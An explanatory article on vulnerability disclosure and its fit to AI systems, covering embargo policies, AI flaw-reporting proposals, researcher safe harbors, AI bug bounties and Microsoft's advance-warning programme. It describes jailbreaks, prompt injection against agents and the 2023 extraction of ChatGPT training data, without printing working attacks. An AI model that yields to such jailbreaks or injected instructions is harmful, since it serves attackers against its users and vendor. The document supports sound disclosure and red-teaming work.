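# Who may see an AI vendor's known flaws: disclosure rules and outside audits

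## How vulnerability disclosure works, and why AI flaws fit it badly

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling others about a security weakness in a computer system, which involves deciding whom to tell, in what order, and after how long a wait. Security researchers and software companies have argued about it for more than fifty years and have settled on some working conventions. Companies that build AI systems now face the same choices about their own products, and they hold most of the evidence of flaws: test results, incident logs, letters from outside researchers, and reports from auditors they paid. The existing conventions cover some of this material well but hardly address other parts of it.

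The *vendor* is the company that builds an AI system and offers it to others. A *flaw* is any property of the system that lets it cause harm or break its stated rules, with or without an attacker. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that someone can exploit to make the system do what its owner forbids. A *finding* is a recorded flaw with the evidence for it, such as a transcript or a test result. The *finder* is the person or organisation that discovered the flaw.

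The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, describes disclosure in *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. People disagree about who besides the vendor should know of a flaw because secrecy affects them differently.

When a flaw stays secret, finders lose credit and their only leverage over a vendor that ignores them, though a few gain because they can sell a secret vulnerability. The vendor gains time to repair the flaw and avoids embarrassment, and silence does it little harm until somebody attacks. Secrecy protects users only until an attacker learns of the flaw, and users cannot tell when that happens. From then on, it only stops them from switching off the feature, watching their logs or changing supplier. An attacker who already knows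 of the flaw benefits for as long as it stays secret.

### Three policies and the arguments between them

*Non-disclosure* means that those who know of a flaw keep it to themselves, sometimes under contract. The argument for it is that people cannot misuse a flaw they don't know about. But others can discover the same flaw independently. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, reports growing evidence that attackers find or buy many of the same vulnerabilities that defenders report. The team cannot tell whether attackers already knew of any particular vulnerability, but it judges that this happens often enough to plan for.

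*Full disclosure* means publishing a flaw's details to everyone as early as possible. Its supporters want potential victims to know as much as attackers do. They also argue that customers cannot demand a repair for a flaw they have never heard of, and that without that demand, a vendor has little commercial reason to make one. Opponents answer that most users can do nothing with technical details until a patch exists, while an attacker of modest skill can use them right away. Supporters usually reply that users who cannot read a security advisory can hire someone who can, though this is more practical for a bank than for a household.

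*Coordinated disclosure* means telling the vendor about a flaw first and the public later, after an agreed period of silence, the *embargo*, in which the vendor can repair it. This lets the public learn of the flaw and the fix at the same time. CERT/CC gives another reason in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*: without an orderly route to publication, people who discover flaws often feel that they must go public to force the vendor to act.

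Most of the dispute within coordinated disclosure is over who sets the publication date. The vendor set it in the older form. Researchers at Google Project Zero worked that way for more than a decade and found that many repairs took over six months and some never came. The team therefore moved to fixed deadlines, where the finder names a date in the first message and publishes then, whether or not the flaw has been repaired. This keeps the threat of full disclosure but carries it out only if the vendor misses the deadline. By July 2025 the team had 2,131 reports under its 90-day rule and had published 95 of them without a patch available to users, so 95.5% met the deadline (grace periods included). One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years.

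These figures come from a team defending its own policy and have no comparison group, and few finders have Google's backing. Still, the difference from the earlier decade is large.

Google Project Zero argues that publishing those 95 reports did little harm to people who used the affected software. A typical report describes one link in a chain of vulnerabilities, and an attacker with the skill to build the rest of the chain could usually have found a substitute for that link. This argument depends on exploitation being difficult.

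### From report to publication

A coordinated disclosure has five steps. The finder sends the vendor a *report*. The vendor *triages* it, which means checking that the flaw is real and judging how serious it is. An *embargo* runs while the vendor works on a *repair*. *Publication* follows, ideally by both parties on the same day. If the finder cannot reach the vendor, or would rather not deal with it, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can contact the vendor instead. CERT/CC decides whether to take the case, helps develop and test patches where necessary, and helps notify other companies whose products contain the same code. Its grounds for early publication include active attacks and a vendor that goes silent, acts in bad faith or denies that the vulnerability exists.

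Triage can be the slowest part. The AI vendor Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. Its public dashboard for that work showed 37,966 candidates by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Including findings that skipped this outside check, 5,087 had gone to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629.

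Published deadlines vary less than one might expect. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days from notification to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If the vendor misses it, the team publishes on day 90, although a vendor within two weeks of a patch can ask for 14 more days. When there is evidence of attacks on real users, the vendor has seven days instead of 90. CERT/CC (2000) announced a stricter rule, which it still applies with exceptions, that it would publish 45 days after the initial report whether or not a patch exists. Anthropic treats 90 days as the industry standard in its policy *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, last updated in March 2026.

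Researchers can also announce that they have reported a flaw without describing it. Willis (2025), writing for Google's Project Zero, announced a trial in which the team names the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. The trial is meant to alert companies that build on the product and will have to pass the patch on. These notices also let anyone see which vendors are late. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero had six unrepaired reports past their deadline, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

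Three institutions keep the system running:

- CERT/CC, which the US defence research agency DARPA set up at Carnegie Mellon University after the Morris worm of 1988, coordinates cases between finders and vendors.
- The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which the non-profit MITRE Corporation has run since 1999, gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier, so that everyone can tell whether they are discussing the same one. Many vendors assign the identifiers for their own products, which leaves them some power to decide what counts.
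- A bug bounty is a vendor's standing offer to pay finders for reports, usually on condition that they follow its rules.

In 2026 disclosure deadlines came into question because AI tools help both attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities faster. The news site The Decoder reports that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had negotiated a five-day embargo on a Linux flaw nicknamed Dirty Frag so that Linux distributions could prepare patches together. Within hours, third parties who had independently discovered the same class of vulnerability published it. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. The Decoder concludes that vendors have lost their head start. One broken embargo is weak evidence for such a general claim, but rediscovery should become more common as more people use similar tools on the same code.

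An article summarised in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for faster repair, large-scale patch coordination and investment in automated fixes. These proposals assume that a fix exists and that somebody can ship it.

### The Multics list

The same assumption appears in one of the earliest records of the practice. Multics was a time-sharing operating system that many people used at once, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, so it had to keep users out of each other's files. In *Repaired Security Bugs in Multics*, Saltzer (1973) told his colleagues that he had begun to list every known way around its protections. Anyone could study the list individually, but he thought it unwise to distribute it widely until the problems were repaired. He said he would publish each description when its repair was installed.

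The note describes five repaired bugs. Three let a user crash the system, one just by giving a file an all-blank name and then deleting the directory that held it. For each bug, Saltzer wanted to discuss how it got into the system, why nobody had caught it, which design principle it violated and whether similar bugs existed. He published to teach people how to build better systems, and he could do so safely because the bugs had already been fixed.

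The restricted list, *List of Multics Security Holes* (Saltzer, 1973), also survives. Saltzer sent it to twelve named people two days later and asked them not to pass it on without telling him. In one entry, an operator had to dial a telephone number to log in the main console whenever the system started up, and a hostile user who rang the number first could take over the machine. The list is a table with columns for each problem's name, nature and fix. Some fixes only tell the reader to wait for the next model of the hardware, but Saltzer remarks that no problem so far had required rethinking how the system was organised. A year later, *Some Recently Repaired Security Holes of Multics* (Saltzer and Hunt, 1974) still called the repairs "conceptually simple readjustments".

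### What changes with AI

Many flaws in AI products are ordinary software bugs, such as a login page that leaks data, and the ordinary disclosure process handles them. Flaws in the model's behaviour are harder to handle this way. A typical example is a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do something its vendor has forbidden. These flaws differ from ordinary bugs in four ways, each of which undermines an assumption behind coordinated disclosure.

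**Behaviour is probabilistic.** A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal on one attempt and a forbidden answer on the next. If a jailbreak works once in 200 attempts, a triager who tries it 20 times has about a 90% chance (0.995^20) of seeing only refusals, and may well close the report as impossible to reproduce. An attacker who tries it 1,000 times has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.995^1000) of succeeding at least once. Confirming a repair takes even more work. To be 95% confident that the success rate has fallen below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a success. (These figures assume that attempts are independent and the wording is fixed, but an attacker is free to reword.) This randomness weakens the assumptions that triage gives a yes or a no, and that somebody can verify that a flaw is fixed and record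 it in a tracker.

**Many flaws have no clean patch.** A programmer can usually trace a software bug to particular lines of code and change them. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and a jailbreak has no equivalent lines to change. The vendor can train the model further, filter its inputs or outputs, or restrict who may use it. Each of these makes attacks succeed less often but seldom stops them entirely, and each may make the model worse at some legitimate tasks.

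This weakens the assumption that an embargo has a natural end. A finder who waits for a complete repair may never disclose the flaw. Existing rules for difficult cases do not help much. CERT/CC allows extra time for what it calls hard changes, such as changes to a technical standard, but those are eventually finished. Google Project Zero publishes at once when a vendor announces that it will not issue a patch, reasoning that a bug not worth repairing is no longer a security matter. Applying that rule to a jailbreak that a vendor takes seriously but cannot fully stop would make a working attack public with no complete fix to follow.

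AI vendors have one advantage when they run a model on their own servers, because they can change it for every user overnight without waiting for users to install anything. They lose this advantage with open-weight models, which anyone may download, because they can publish an improved version but can't recall the old one.

**One flaw may affect several vendors' models.** Vendors train their models on overlapping data by similar methods, so an input that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat another's. Coordinated disclosure works best when a single vendor can make the repair and has the strongest claim to hear first. If ten vendors share a flaw, telling only one leaves the other nine vendors' users exposed, but telling all ten makes a leak more likely. The same problem has arisen in software disclosure. Google Project Zero lists extended deadlines in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest, 216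 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, a family of flaws in processors from several manufacturers. Anthropic makes an exception in its own policy for patterns that affect many projects at once, where it aims to give every maintainer the information and support they need before the finding becomes public.

Nobody seems to have settled the equivalent for AI models. In May 2026 *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, urged people who run reporting programmes to decide whether universal jailbreaks are in scope, who triages them, and how long the embargo should last when the affected party is "every API consumer", meaning every business that has built a product on the model. Those businesses cannot repair the model, but they could add their own checks if somebody warned them, which is the argument for sharing a finding with selected parties during the embargo.

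**Some findings describe dangerous abilities.** Anthropic's dashboard records good work but also illustrates this problem. A model that can find thousands of real vulnerabilities for defenders could do the same for an attacker. That ability is a finding that belongs in the vendor's files beside the model's jailbreaks, even though the model has not malfunctioned. The vendor can train the model to refuse certain requests or limit who may use it, but the skill stays in the weights, tied to the general programming ability that customers pay for.

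Vulnerability disclosure assumes that publication becomes safe once a fix is out, which may not hold when the flaw is a dangerous ability, such as being able to mount cyberattacks. The vendor also may not be the party that most needs to know, because the people who can act on the news are mostly maintainers of exposed software, operators of hospitals and power grids, and governments. Some of this information does become public. *Policy Pulse* describes the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first government assessment of a leading model's ability to mount cyberattacks, and a result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the second.

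Project Zero's compromise, announcing that a flaw has been reported without giving details, also doesn't carry over easily to AI. Willis calls such an announcement "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", which is fair for software, since everyone already assumes that any complex program has vulnerabilities. But announcing that a particular model can design a particular weapon tells an attacker which model to get hold of, and that may be most of what the attacker needed.

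### How a vendor comes to hold findings

*Testing* means running a system on chosen inputs and recording what it does. *Evaluation* uses test results and other evidence to answer a question about the system, for instance whether it would give real help to someone planning a cyberattack. An outside organisation that tests a system or examines a vendor's evidence is an *evaluator*. An *audit* is an outside check of a vendor's claims or practices against a stated standard, using information that is not public. How much any of these can establish depends on access, which specialists divide into finer levels than the two basic ones:

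- *Black-box access*: the tester sees only the model's outputs.
- *White-box access*: the tester also sees the model's weights and its internal states as it runs.

Findings reach a vendor by four routes, and the routes differ in who else knows.

1. The vendor's own tests. No outsider need know that the finding exists, or even that the test took place.
2. Reports from outsiders. The finder knows everything in the report and can, in principle, publish it.
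3. Incident records, such as logs of misuse or of a system that did damage. Victims may know what happened to them, but rarely why, or how often it happened to others.
4. Audits that the vendor commissioned. The auditor knows, but the contract decides what it may say.

Disclosure deadlines developed around the second route, where someone outside the company holds the finding. A 90-day deadline has force because that person will publish when the time is up. The vendor may still ask to control the timing. Anthropic's bug bounty terms support researchers' right to publish, but ask them not to tell any third party that a vulnerability even exists until the company has confirmed in writing. That request sets no end date, although the terms also refer finders to the general guidelines of HackerOne, the company that hosts the programme. When Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's software, its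 default deadline is 90 days. Some vendors also offer a *safe harbor*, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith. This protects the finder but doesn't determine when the public hears about the flaw.

On the first route, no outsider finds the flaw, so there is no disclosure deadline. The vendor decides whether a result from its own tests is a flaw, whether it is serious, and whether to tell anyone. On the third and fourth routes, outsiders either have only part of the information or have all of it but must keep it confidential.

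A practice from software security could narrow the gap a little. For each vulnerability in other people's code that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a *hash*, a short string computed from the details of the finding that cannot be used to recover them. Once the details are published, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the finding has not changed. The ledger had 7,349 entries at the start of November 2026. A vendor could keep a similar ledger for flaws in its own models, so that outsiders could later establish that it knew of a given flaw by a given day. They would have to rely on the day the hash was made public, because the commitment dates in Anthropic's ledger come from the company's own records and can be earlier. The ledger would also provide no evidence about findings the vendor never entered.

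## Researchers who report flaws without a contract

The outsiders who find flaws in AI systems and could publish them are often academics or hobbyists with ordinary customer accounts. They test the systems without asking permission and have agreed to nothing except the terms of service. Such researchers have discovered many jailbreaks, as well as ways to remove a model's safeguards by training it further. When they write to the vendor, it doesn't have to answer them, and it can close their accounts.

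In March 2025, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a flaw-reporting system for outside researchers in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The 34 authors include academics, lawyers, staff of bug-bounty companies, and people from Google, Microsoft and the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. They argue that AI researchers have no habit of reporting flaws, that there are few channels for reports, and that testers lack legal protection. They propose three remedies drawn from software security: a standard flaw report, vendor programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who find them, and a centre that passes reports to every affected company.

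### The form, the programme and the centre

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel say a flaw report should include the system tested, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags that help the recipient decide what to handle first. When the flaw is in a model's output, the finder should also say how often the relevant prompts produce the bad output. A reviewer who knows that a jailbreak rarely works has less reason to close the report after the model refuses a few times.

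In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built software for reporting AI flaws after consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations. Their form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing or sending such material can be a crime, so a "yes" to the third question ends the report and takes the finder to guidance on the proper authorities.

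The same team compared 12 forms from vendors, security bodies and incident databases. The longest had 53 fields and the shortest seven. Most recorded the model's name and little else about the system, which isn't much help to an engineer. Claude, for instance, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface, or other companies' products such as the code editor Cursor. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms had a field for whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, although the recipients of reports called this critical for setting priorities.

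Each vendor would also need a disclosure programme, with a place to send reports and a published policy on what testers may do. Longpre and Appel want these programmes to accept reports of safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security flaws. They want people who report a flaw to be able to stay anonymous while discussing with the vendor how to reproduce and fix it, which an email address alone doesn't allow.

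Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for disclosure policies at 264 companies with substantial AI products and found no channel for reporting flaws at 36% of them. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that provide the underlying models, only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI.

The last piece is an AI Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and route them to whoever could act on them, such as suppliers of training data, vendors, companies that host models, app developers and government agencies. The public would hear about the flaws after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the delay and help settle requests for more time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how the centre could route reports by letting recipients subscribe to tags. For example, Meta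 might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to "Impacts: Cybersecurity".

### One flaw, several vendors

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak in vendor A's chatbot that also works on vendor B's chatbot and on an open-weight model from vendor C.

1. At first only the researcher knows. To learn whether the flaw transfers, she has to try it on the other models, and her test of B's chatbot may break a second company's terms of service.
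2. She writes the report. With FLARE-AI she can generate the file on her own computer and the service keeps no copy, so still nobody else knows.
3. She sends it. If she writes only to A, then B and C will hear only if A tells them, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that vendors share reports with competitors. With FLARE-AI she can send one file to all three vendors and to CERT/CC. With a coordination centre she would send it once, and the centre would choose the recipients.
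4. The vendors work on repairs. All three now know the method, as do any agencies and app developers that subscribe to the relevant tags. A and B can update their hosted models, but old copies of C's model stay in use.
5. The public learns of the flaw, including anyone who wants to attack the people still running C's old version.

Which vendors hear about the flaw depends largely on the tags at step 3. If the researcher had tested only A's chatbot, she would probably have tagged only A's model, and B would hear nothing unless somebody guessed that the flaw might transfer. A centre with technical staff, unlike an automatic mailing list, could test that guess.

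The two designs also differ in who holds the reports. A centre that keeps them can notice when five reports describe the same weakness, but its store of unrepaired flaws is an attractive target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues avoided this risk in FLARE-AI by storing nothing and letting the finder choose the recipients. However, nobody supervises the embargo. A, B and C may each ask for a different publication date, and the researcher has to agree on one with three companies that have no reason to talk to each other. The team had not yet measured whether its form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

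### The ChatGPT disclosure of 2023

A 2023 case followed most of these steps without a centre. Nasr and colleagues (2023) found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training data word for word, which they described in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They extracted several megabytes for about $200, including a real email address and telephone number. OpenAI had trained the model in a way that should have discouraged this, and existing tests for memorisation had detected almost none.

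The team gave the dates in a blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*:

| Date (2023) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Milad Nasr notices odd behaviour while working on another paper | The team, which doesn't yet understand it |
| 31 July | The team matches ChatGPT's output to a public dataset | The team |
| 30 August | The team sends OpenAI a draft of its paper | The team and OpenAI |
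| 28 November | The team publishes, 90 days after notifying OpenAI | Everyone |

The researchers also sent early drafts to the makers of the public models they had studied, including Falcon, Mistral and LLaMA. They thus did a coordination centre's work themselves. Their account doesn't mention any notice to the people whose contact details the model had memorised, and probably no one could have drawn up a full list of them.

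OpenAI worked with the team on a mitigation, but the blog post distinguishes between blocking an exploit, which is one particular attack, and repairing the underlying vulnerability. A filter can stop one kind of prompt fairly easily, but the model still contains the memorised text, and a different attack may extract it. The 90 days were enough to block the exploit, and the team thought repairing the vulnerability was much harder.

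The repair may have been incomplete. In The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, a reporter said he tried the attack on a version of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud and still got a result. This was one informal trial, but when two companies host the same model, both have to install the repair, so researchers may need to notify both.

The team could have waited to publish until OpenAI removed the memorised text, which might have required a new model. By publishing sooner, it warned other vendors that their own tests could miss the same problem. Nicholas Carlini, who helped confirm the flaw, later co-wrote the 2025 proposal with 33 others.

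### What an uninvited tester risks in the United States

OpenAI cooperated in that case, but testers cannot count on such cooperation. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven vendors and described the risks under US law.

The major vendors' terms of service prohibited jailbreaking and other ways of bypassing a model's safeguards, which is much of what a safety tester does. The terms allowed the vendor to sue or to close the account, often without explanation or appeal. The researchers knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. An artist who reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem" repeatedly lost access without warning and soon lost hundreds of dollars in unrefunded fees. An academic may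 lose more, because other projects often depend on the same account.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. It is unclear how the law applies to someone who types an unexpected prompt into a public chatbot. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought a dismissal by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

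The same statute has criminal penalties. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy defines good-faith research as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", and a chatbot that gives biased or dangerous advice may have neither. The policy is also only a department statement, so a later administration could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

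Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Security researchers already had an exemption, and AI researchers petitioned for one that would cover studies of bias and other trustworthiness problems in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress refused the new exemption in October 2024. The US Copyright Office had advised that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. Vendors can still ban researchers' accounts, which is the most common penalty.

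The harms to AI researchers that Longpre and colleagues document are mostly account suspensions. Their examples of legal threats come largely from older fields such as computer security and social media research. They also say that researchers choose milder topics, or share findings only with close contacts, because they fear reprisals. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who do such research, so it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start.

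### The safe harbor and its critics

The 2024 proposal asks vendors for two promises. Under the *legal safe harbor*, a vendor would not sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorised under computer-misuse law, waive the terms of service that forbid it, and, if somebody else sued them, say publicly that they had acted in good faith. Under the *technical safe harbor*, the vendor would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an appeal if it did, and reinstate anyone it had suspended by mistake. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case for safe harbors to US policymakers and described the vendors' existing position as an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws.

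The obvious objection to a safe harbor is that it would protect bad actors. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon could claim to be testing the model, and the vendor would have promised not to act against them.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the safe harbor protects only researchers who follow its rules. Researchers must test only the systems that the policy covers, report what they find promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not disrupt the service, harm users or use other people's data. Anyone who breaks these rules, or does something already illegal, has no protection when the vendor or a court later reviews their conduct. Longpre and colleagues therefore expect that the safe harbor won't increase misuse.

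This argument is convincing for lawsuits. A promise not to sue does little for a criminal if it lapses once the facts come out, and few criminals were relying on such a promise. The argument is less convincing for accounts, because the vendor has to decide whether to allow access while the testing is still going on. A researcher probing for weapons information and a person who wants that information may send identical prompts, and if the vendor later finds bad faith, the user already has the answer.

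The 2024 proposal offers two ways to deal with this. In the first, universities or non-profits would vet researchers in advance and give them access through the institution's keys, so that the vendor could trace misuse to the institution responsible. In the second, the vendor would keep suspending suspicious accounts but would have to offer a transparent appeal, preferably with independent reviewers. Vetting probably excludes more impostors, but it also excludes hobbyists who have no institution. Anyone could appeal a suspension, but a researcher may be locked out for weeks.

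Both safe harbors depend on who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic kept that decision at their "sole discretion". Longpre and colleagues consider removing that clause the most important condition of a legal safe harbor, because otherwise the company embarrassed by a report also decides whether the researcher deserves protection.

### HackerOne's version

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt for their own programmes. Customers who adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. Cohen, who presented the safe harbor to the press, is another of the 34 authors.

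HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, its guide for customers, adds that neither side should decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that if they disagree they should look to accepted best practice. It also says that a company may not withdraw the protection retroactively. These principles come close to the 2024 proposal, although the guide names no arbitrator for disputes that best practice doesn't resolve.

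The harbor leaves several gaps:

- It covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. A shop that builds a customer-service chatbot on another vendor's model can authorise tests of its own chatbot, but the model's vendor has promised nothing.
- Adopting it doesn't change a programme's scope. A company can display the badge and still refuse to consider jailbreaks.
- The listed promises don't include keeping a tester's account open.
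- It doesn't bind prosecutors. A company's authorisation should help a tester accused of unauthorised access, but it cannot make it legal to generate illegal images.

HackerOne switches on its older harbor for security research by default in new programmes. Customers have to choose the AI version.

### What the bug bounties cover

Companies decide which flaws they will accept reports about. Piao and colleagues examined disclosure policies up to August 2025 and counted how many of the policies that mentioned each kind of flaw accepted reports of it. All accepted reports of unauthorised access to data, and nine of ten accepted reports of model theft. Ten of 14 accepted reports of *prompt injection*, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document take control of an AI system that reads them. Only three of 11 accepted reports of jailbreaks.

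The companies' reasons match the differences between AI flaws and ordinary bugs. Google wrote that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that stopping jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Meta excluded problems that testers cannot consistently reproduce, and OpenAI excluded some that it could not fix directly. These are sensible reasons to refuse to pay a bounty, since a company could otherwise owe money for every rewording of the same trick, but they are weaker reasons for giving researchers nowhere to send their reports.

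The current programmes mostly separate jailbreaks from other flaws. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It had earlier invited selected testers to attack one product's biological and chemical safeguards (*Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025). Anthropic runs a comparable scheme by invitation, with secrecy terms set out in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The Google entries below come from the surveys by Piao and colleagues and by the FLARE-AI team.

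| Programme | Flaws in scope | Jailbreaks | Must finders keep silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (public) | Hijacked or harmful AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Out of scope | The announcement has no rule on this |
| OpenAI bio bug bounty (by invitation, July 2025) | A single prompt that defeats all ten biology and chemistry questions | In scope, $25,000 for the first | Yes: a non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications |
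| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty (by invitation) | Failures of the model's safeguards | In scope | Yes: participants may disclose only that the programme exists and that they take part |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program (public) | Security flaws and three of four categories of prompt attack | Out of scope; content violations go to other channels | No: the programme has a route to public disclosure |

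OpenAI's public programme accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least half the time. The threshold makes triage easier, but it excludes some serious flaws. If an attack works one time in ten and 1,000 agents read the page that contains it, the attacker controls about 100 of them. OpenAI can still reward reports of other flaws case by case if the flaws lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

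Researchers paid for jailbreaks have thus usually had to keep them secret. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many topics, against safeguards it had not yet released. It makes sense to keep a working method for extracting weapons information secret, but OpenAI's agreement covers "all" findings and communications, and the announcement gives no end date for the secrecy. If the vendor ignored a participant's report of a serious jailbreak, the participant could not safely tell the public, and so would have given up the threat of publication that makes a disclosure deadline work.

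Anthropic has since opened another route, a HackerOne programme where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks, meaning ways to get forbidden help with cyberattacks from its Claude Fable 5 model.

### What vendors had adopted by late 2026

Vendors adopted parts of the proposals, starting with the legal promises. After reading an early draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the wording was still ambiguous. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found that no major foundation model developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

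HackerOne's text gave vendors an easy way to change this, but there is little public evidence that the largest ones adopted it. Anthropic closed its old disclosure programme on HackerOne in May 2026 and moved reports to a new one. At that time, the old programme's record listed the security harbor as adopted, but the AI field was blank. Anthropic may simply not have updated a programme it was about to close, and the new programme may have different terms.

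The scope of reporting has widened. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's cyber-jailbreak programme both accept flaws that a conventional security programme would have rejected. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also helped develop FLARE-AI, and several of the organisations involved have committed to connect to its routing system. This falls some way short of a coordination centre with authority to set an embargo across competing vendors. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2026 that AI flaw reporting was still "decades behind" its software equivalent.

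All of these commitments are voluntary, so a vendor can narrow them when it likes. Farid Johnson, a co-author and the policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that the 34-author paper also urges governments to give priority, when buying AI systems, to those that third parties have evaluated. A vendor that wanted public contracts would then have a commercial reason to let outsiders test its products.

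## Advance warning to chosen recipients

During an embargo, a vendor can warn selected outsiders, such as antivirus companies, who can protect users before a fix is ready. But each additional recipient could leak the information, and people who aren't warned stay exposed without knowing it.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft releases most of its security patches on one Tuesday each month. An attacker can study a new patch to work out which flaw it repairs, then attack customers who haven't installed it. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft gives security companies details of the flaws before the release, so their products can block attacks from the first day.

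According to Microsoft's FAQ about the programme, as of July 2026, an applicant must sign a non-disclosure agreement, sell security products or services that protect Microsoft's customers, write its own protections, and show that it can keep the data secret. Companies that sell tools for attacking networks cannot join, even if their customers use those tools only for authorised tests. Applicants must also disclose any obligation to report vulnerabilities to a third party.

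Partners receive technical details, signs of attack such as malicious web addresses, and occasionally *proof-of-concept code*, which demonstrates that a flaw can be exploited. In return, they report to Microsoft 10 days after each release on how useful the information was, and after 30 days on which vulnerabilities they covered. Microsoft can suspend or expel partners that fall short. How early a partner hears depends on its tier:

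| Tier | Notice before the patch | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies that the law obliges to report vulnerabilities; they get general information and no proof-of-concept code |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Other new partners |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced partners that share data on threats and have no such legal obligation |
| Validate | Not stated | Invited partners that test Microsoft's guidance, also with no such obligation |

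### The suspected leak of 2025

In July 2025, attackers broke into many organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* (Windows Central) reports that the targets included US federal and state agencies, universities, energy companies and the National Nuclear Security Administration.

The timing made people suspect MAPP. The security site Red Hot Cyber (2025) reports that Microsoft alerted partners to the SharePoint vulnerabilities on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. According to ProPublica, Microsoft's analysis found Chinese hackers exploiting SharePoint weaknesses as early as 7 July, the day before the patch came out. The hackers then found a way around the patch, and Microsoft had to issue another.

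Dustin Childs, head of threat awareness at Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, thought someone in the programme had probably leaked the details. He also noticed that Microsoft gave partners no guidance on two related vulnerabilities that followed. In Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?*, he speculated that this was because Microsoft no longer trusted the channel, but added that its staff might have been too busy with repairs. Another researcher quoted there said a leak may not have been the only route.

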